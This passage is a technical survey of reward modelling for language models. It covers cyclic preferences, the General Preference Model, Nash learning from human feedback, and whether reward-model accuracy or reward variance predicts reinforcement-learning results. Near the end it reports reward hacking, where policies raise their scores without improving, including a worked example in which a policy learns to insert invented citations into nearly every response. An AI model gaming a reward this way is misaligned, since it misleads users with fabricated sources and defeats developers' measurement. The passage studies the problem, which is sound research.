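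Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, collected such data from seven open-weight language models. Each model repeatedly compared every pair among 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings of the question. The items were jokes, people in a driverless car's path, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Under any single score with independent noise, if i beats j and j beats k, then i should beat k at a rate no lower than the larger of those two rates. The models violated this condition by more than noise could explain on nearly every task, even with the wording and order held fixed. For example, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

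The condition can fail without a cycle, as in the 0.51, 0.99, 0.51 example, so the test also counts failures that don't involve cycles. Chawla and colleagues found that a mixture of several consistent orders often predicted the choices better than one order, and they interpret this as a single model having several sets of preferences. That interpretation is less convincing for half-lives, because they have a correct order. The half-life mixture for DeepSeek-R1 14B had the equivalent of about four orders, and the extra ones probably reflect different kinds of mistake.

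Human votes in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots, do not fit a single ranking either. But *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that the votes had a Condorcet winner, a chatbot that beat each of the others, so cycles among the rest do not matter to someone who only wants the best one.

### Models that score the pair

A model can represent a cycle if it reads both responses together and outputs a preference probability for the pair. But its preference may depend on the order of the responses, and comparing K responses with one another takes on the order of K² evaluations, whereas a reward model needs K.

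Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid both problems with the General Preference Model (GPM). It gives each response a short list of numbers instead of a single score. With two numbers per response, (a, b) for y and (a', b') for y', the predicted log-odds are

s(y, y') = a · b' − b · a'

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, as it should. If b = b' = 1, the formula reduces to a − a', as in the Bradley-Terry model. The formula reproduces the cycle when A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle centered on the origin. Each response beats the next by the same amount, and a radius of about 0.68 gives a probability of 0.6 for all three pairs.

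Two numbers per response cannot represent every pattern of preferences. They place each response at a point in the plane, where it beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it. Three responses that form a cycle must surround the center, so no fourth response can beat all three. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), which proposes a successor to the GPM, built data with this four-response pattern from UltraFeedback and found that the two-number GPM failed to learn the cycle. With more numbers per response, the GPM can represent any set of preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

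Zhang and colleagues tested the GPM on artificial cycles, also built from UltraFeedback, in which each response beats the next on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness. The GPM predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, and Bradley-Terry reward models predicted 50% to 63%. A single score can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so 63% is close to the maximum of 67%, although Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley-Terry results with random guessing.

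On RewardBench, the GPM raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with Gemma 2B and from 90.6% to 91.9% with Llama 3.1 8B, using the best of four list sizes. The GPM's ability to represent cycles is unlikely to explain these gains, because the benchmark compares one preferred response with one rejected response at a time. Some other feature of the GPM, such as how it scales its outputs for each prompt, may have made it easier to train.

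When Zhang and colleagues used the two kinds of model to train Llama 3 8B, the GPM gave the higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all 12 comparisons. The responses also grew longer. With win rates adjusted for length, the Bradley-Terry reward model did better in 10 of the 12.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A model of pairs leaves open what the language model should write, since no response has a score to maximize. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, answer with game theory. Two language models each write a response, and each tries to win the comparison. The goal is a model π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent:

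maximize over π the minimum over π' of P(π beats π')

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy. In the cycle at 0.6, a model at equilibrium writes A, B and C each a third of the time, and no opponent can beat it in more than half of comparisons. A model that always wrote A would lose 60% of comparisons to one that always wrote C.

Liu and colleagues prove that, when preferences have no exact ties and there is a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium is to write only that response. In the 0.51, 0.99, 0.51 example, Nash learning therefore always writes A, while the Borda count chooses B. Voting theorists call the Nash learning rule maximal lotteries. Gölz and colleagues prove that it attains the lowest distortion any method can guarantee, 2.53 at ρ = 5, under any KL limit and any comparison distribution. In the example with the rarely written response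 C, Nash learning would compare A and B directly and choose A.

Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium also represents the preferences of a diverse population better. In a version of their example, 30% of people prefer B to A, 35% prefer A to C and 35% prefer C to B, and each group is indifferent about the other two pairs. Maximizing reward always produces A, while the Nash solution produces A and B 35% of the time each and C 30% of the time.

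The contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. The three scores differ by less than 0.07, so with β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes each response equally often, a model trained with RLHF would write A about 45% of the time, C 32% and B 23%. Munos and colleagues also describe the Nash solution as less sensitive to small changes in the population. That is true in this example, but in the 0.51, 0.99, 0.51 example the Nash solution is more sensitive. If η(A, B) fell to 0.49, the unpenalized equilibrium would switch entirely from A to B, while the Borda count would choose B in both cases.

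A second advantage they cite is independence from the comparison distribution. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a model of pairs learns η for every pair that occurs, however rare, whereas a reward model's closest fit depends on how often each pair occurs. With limited data, both are less accurate on rare pairs.

In practice, a language model cannot search over all opponents. In the Nash-MD algorithm, the current model writes one response and a blend of the current and initial models writes the other. The reward is the preference model's probability that the first response wins, minus one half, with a penalty for moving away from the initial model. For a small set of responses, Munos and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the equilibrium of the penalized game.

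Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on summaries of Reddit posts, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as judge. The best version beat an RLHF model in 59.8% of comparisons, but results varied widely with the blend. A version that trained only against the initial model won 14.8%. The researchers do not claim that the experiment shows Nash learning is superior, because they used different preference models for the two approaches and did not tune the settings extensively.

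### The case for a single score

Developers can use a single score without believing that preferences are perfectly consistent. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes the family of reward models that Pukdee and colleagues used to relabel their test pairs, accepts that human preferences are often intransitive. It treats the Bradley-Terry model as a smooth approximation and tries to repair the data first. The developers repeatedly train a reward model, find the pairs it predicts wrongly or with low confidence, and collect similar examples for closer checking. Agreement rose to 93% on objective judgments and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. This is good evidence of cleaner labels, but the process may also remove the honest disagreement that produces cycles.

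Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) respond to the voting-theory objections in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, where they ask why RLHF works so well if it violates nearly all the basic axioms of voting theory. As Dong and colleagues summarize it, their answer is that RLHF does follow pairwise majorities and choose a Condorcet winner if a single person labels each pair. The majority on a pair is then that one label. If annotators label every pair and the labels contain no cycle, the best response wins all its comparisons, the second-best wins all but one, and so on, so counting wins gives the right order. But this only shows agreement with the labels collected. When 51% of people prefer A to B, one label is nearly a coin toss and is weak evidence of what the majority prefers.

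*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* responds to Gölz and colleagues. It finds that RLHF can produce a model nearly as useful on average as the best possible one when the training comparisons come from the same distribution as the reference model's responses. When the two distributions differ, the loss in usefulness is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. The limit of 2.53 still applies to every method in the worst case, so no method can be nearly optimal for all populations and all KL limits. But the result suggests that collecting comparisons between the reference model's own responses is an easier remedy than abandoning scores.

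## Whether an accurate reward model trains a better language model

Developers care about a reward model's ranking error because they use its scores to get better responses from a language model. In best-of-N sampling, the language model generates N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the developer uses the scores to train the language model itself, which researchers call the policy. Ranking accuracy predicts results well in best-of-N sampling but much less well in reinforcement learning.

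### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the scores, so scores of 3, 1 and 0 lead to the same choice as 3, 2.99 and 2.98. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N sampling, because it always picks the best of the N candidates.

Among imperfect reward models, higher accuracy does not guarantee better choices, because only mistakes about the top candidate matter. Suppose a language model writes responses A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and writes a fourth response, D, once in a billion times. Their true rewards are 1, 0.5, 0 and −1, so the model's mean reward is 0.35. With four candidates per prompt, three possible orders give these results:

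| Order of scores, best first | Accuracy over the six pairs | Mean true reward of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 100% | 0.76 |
| B, A, C, D | 83% | 0.56 |
| A, D, C, B | 50% | 0.59 |

The last order gets half the pairs wrong but still keeps A whenever A is among the candidates.

### Why reinforcement learning depends on score sizes

Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, sample responses from the policy and adjust its parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. In the simplest case, the policy has a separate parameter θ for each response, and the probability of a response is proportional to exp(θ). The slope of the mean score with respect to the parameter of response y is

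π(y|x) · [h(x, y) − mean score]

A response therefore gains probability if it scores above the policy's current mean, and it gains faster the further above the mean it is. If the policy's usual responses all have nearly the same score, every slope is close to zero and training hardly changes the policy.

Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the variance of the score over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the mean squared score difference between two such responses:

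reward variance = ½ · E[(Δh)²]

Accuracy depends only on the sign of Δh, so a reward model can have perfect accuracy and almost no reward variance. The table compares three reward functions for the four responses above:

| | True reward | Compressed reward | Misordered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| D | −1 | −1 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy | 100% | 100% | 50% |
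| Reward variance | 0.15 | 0.00006 | 0.16 |
| Initial growth of the true reward | 1 | 0.02 | 0.71 |

The last row gives the speed at which the policy's mean true reward starts to rise, relative to training on the true reward. The compressed reward has the same order and range as the true one, but nearly all of its range separates D from the rest, and the policy almost never writes D, so training on it is 50 times slower. The misordered reward works far better because it clearly separates A from B and C.

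With a KL penalty, more training does not make up for small differences in reward. At β = 0.1, the best policy under the true reward writes A 99% of the time. The best policy under the compressed reward writes A only 23% of the time, and its mean true reward is 0.38, barely above the initial 0.35.

### The theorem on slow training

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the mean of any reward by a fixed amount is at least a constant times

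(reward variance)^(−1/3)

where the variance is an average over the training prompts for the initial policy. This holds for language models in general. For a policy with one parameter per response, the exponent is −1/2. In the example, the compressed reward has 2,500 times less variance, so the second bound is 50 times higher, which matches the slowdown.

It follows that for any initial policy, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow. Razin and colleagues also construct a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but still trains the policy quickly, because it scores one good response much higher than all the others. The misordered reward above is built the same way. However, the guaranteed training time is inversely proportional to the initial probability of the good response, and any particular long text has a tiny probability. The result about slow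 training is therefore more relevant to real language models than the one about fast training.

Multiplying the compressed reward by 50 would restore the differences between A, B and C exactly. But a real reward model also makes small errors, which would grow by the same factor, and estimates of the slope from a few sampled responses are noisy. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change their results.

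### Experiments with reward variance

To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO, a policy-gradient method. A published reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for human judgment and supplied the true reward. They trained five reward models on UltraFeedback prompts and varied the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy itself. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves every ranking:

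| Reward function | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, scaled down on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

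The scaled-down version of ArmoRM raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For roughly the first pass through the training prompts, one of the trained reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than ArmoRM itself did. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models leveled off sooner and could reverse.

After half a pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the increase in true reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback's. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. But these correlations come from six reward functions, one of which was designed to be accurate and ineffective. In three variations with the smaller Pythia-1B, variance correlated at only 0.26 to 0.41, and the average at 0.29 to 0.89.

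The results also depend on how Razin and colleagues put the reward functions on a common scale. They divided each function's scores by their standard deviation over all responses to 500 prompts. This makes the total variance 1, and the reward variance is the part that lies between responses to the same prompt. ArmoRM's reward variance of 0.256 therefore means that about three quarters of its variation is between prompts, where it affects neither accuracy nor the direction of training. Dividing by the total standard deviation shrinks the useful differences within prompts, which may explain why training on ArmoRM started slowly. When Razin and colleagues instead scaled by the variation within prompts, for Pythia-1B, the correlation for reward variance fell from 0.41 to 0.28, and the correlation for accuracy on the policy's responses rose from 0.29 to 0.42.

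### Different policies, different best reward models

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that separates only responses a policy never writes gives that policy nothing to learn from, though it may suit another policy well. Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models and six policies. The first row gives each reward model's score on the original RewardBench, and the other rows give the increase in ArmoRM's score for each policy:

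| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
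| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Each of the three smallest policies had a different best reward model. The three larger policies all did best with the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench, although for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct the differences are within the variation between runs. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the scores it gave rose more than any other reward model's. But its accuracy on the policies' responses was only 64% to 68%, and much of the rise did not appear in ArmoRM's scores.

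Variance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some algorithms largely remove it. The standard form of GRPO, another common policy-gradient method, subtracts the mean score of a prompt's sampled responses and divides by their standard deviation. With two responses, the better one gets the same positive number and the worse one the same negative number, whatever their scores. Razin and colleagues describe sampling two responses per prompt. When they switched to GRPO, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the smallest gain for Pythia-1B and the largest for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so a reward model's effect still depended on the policy.

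### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, is the benchmark most directly designed to predict such results. It replaces most of the original's pairs with sets of four responses, one correct and three wrong. A reward model gets credit only if it scores the correct response highest, so misordering any of the three pairs counts as an error, and guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factuality, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic and ties. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so developers are less likely to have already trained on them. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

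The ties section also tests the size of score differences, using questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Part of the section's grade depends on whether every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and the rest on whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. If red scores 2.0, green 1.5 and brown 1.2, the order is right, but the gap of 0.3 between green and brown is smaller than the spread of 0.5 between red and green. Training a policy on these scores would reward choosing red over green more than choosing green over brown.

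Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the best score in the original paper, 84.1, ahead of the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. But it picked the right response for only 66.3% of the prompts with precise instructions. *Skill-RM* (2026) also lists the Skywork model at 84.1, ahead of a system that scores responses against written criteria, at 82.3. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports beating the Skywork model by combining criteria for each prompt, an overall score and automatic checks of explicit requirements. Some published scores are higher because they come from an easier test. For example, *R-Align* (2026) gives the language model Qwen3-14B a score of 87.9, but on pairs, where guessing gives 50%.

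### RewardBench 2 scores and trained models

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 sampling on seven tasks, including math, coding and factual questions. Each reward model's average result across the tasks was compared with its RewardBench 2 score, and the correlation was 0.87. They used a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the candidate answers. Stronger language models often answered correctly in most of their 16 attempts, which left few wrong answers for the reward models to reject, so the correlation may not hold with stronger language models.

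For reinforcement learning, they trained the same language model with PPO, an older policy-gradient method, using 17 reward models. Its average score on nine tasks was 54.1 before training, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3. Six of the 17 show the pattern:

| Starting model of the reward model | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
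| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

A very low benchmark score predicted failure, but above about 50 the score made little difference. Nine reward models that shared the policy's starting model and training prompts scored between 49.8 and 68.7 on the benchmark, and all led to PPO results between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the highest benchmark score gave the best result in the table with best-of-16 sampling but almost no improvement with PPO.

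Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage and conclude that a reward model should start from the same line of models as the policy. A shared distant ancestor was not enough in their experiments, since Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both derive from the same Llama base model. They do not establish why lineage matters, but they found that reward models slightly favor text from their own starting model, so a mismatched reward model may train the policy to write more like another model. Their evidence comes from only one policy and three mismatched reward models, all three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Razin and colleagues trained two Pythia policies with four reward models from outside the Pythia family, yet all four raised both policies' ArmoRM scores.

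Later results also show that reward models with similar accuracy can lead to different policies. *R-Align* trained Qwen3-8B with two language models as judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had comparable benchmark accuracy. The reward rose steadily with both, but the policy kept improving only with Qwen3-14B, and its performance collapsed with RRM-32B. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that reward models with higher RewardBench scores did not always give better chat results. Training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model made responses longer, while response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

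### When the policy moves away from the test pairs

A reward model's accuracy is an average over a distribution of comparisons, and in reinforcement learning the relevant comparisons are between the policy's own responses. In the experiments with Pythia-2.8B, the reward model that ranked UltraFeedback responses best, at 76.2%, was the worst of the five trained models on the policy's responses, at 58.7%. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's responses tended to cause reward hacking, in which the policy's score rises but its responses don't improve.

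Testing on the policy's initial responses helps, but those responses change during training. Suppose a reward model ranks every pair correctly except that it always prefers a response with an invented citation to one without. If 1% of the policy's responses contain one, only about 2% of random pairs have exactly one such response, and accuracy is 98%. Training then makes invented citations more common:

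| Share of responses with an invented citation | Accuracy on the policy's responses |
|---|---|
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 98% |

By the end, accuracy is back at 98%, although nearly every response contains an invented citation. Even continuous testing on the policy's current responses could miss this problem if the testing started late. A KL penalty may not prevent the problem either. If an invented citation adds 1 to the score and β is 0.1, the best policy under this reward model includes one in 99.6% of responses.

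Best-of-N sampling limits the damage because it does not change the language model. With 16 candidates, the chance that at least one has an invented citation is 15%, so at most 15% of the chosen responses have one. This may partly explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results better than PPO results.

### Accuracy and its supplements

Accuracy is still useful because measuring it requires only preference labels, while testing reward models directly requires a full training run for each one. It also helps identify reward models that would ruin a policy, such as the one with flipped labels. Razin and colleagues found that policies trained with accurate reward models usually reach a given true reward while moving less from the initial policy, which reduces the risk of reward hacking.

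They recommend measuring reward variance on the policy's own responses alongside accuracy. Developers already use variance to choose training prompts. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) explains that a prompt gives the policy no signal when all sampled responses get the same reward, so some methods drop prompts that are too easy or too hard, or pick prompts with high reward variance more often.

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some ranking errors help. Suppose a policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and bad ones otherwise, with true rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1. The mean reward is −0.62. Each response's parameter grows at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the mean, which is 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the excellent response and 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre one. The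 policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre response and can stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1, that response's parameter starts to fall and the policy moves directly toward the excellent one.

The same effect appeared when Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. If one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding it only when it followed both could teach it both. In some cases, half credit worked better.

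Their proposed measure, harm-aware accuracy, excludes a ranking error if the rejected response scores below the policy's mean, since training will usually make such a response less likely anyway. For example, if the preferred response scores 0.1, the rejected one 0.2 and the mean is 0.5, the error does not count. This may exclude too many errors, because the preferred response is also below the mean, and training will tend to make it less likely even if it is excellent.

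To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the increase in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with that increase stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. Weighting pairs by how likely the policy was to generate them did not consistently help. Since no measure yet predicts the outcome reliably, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own language model instead of using the published reward model as it is.
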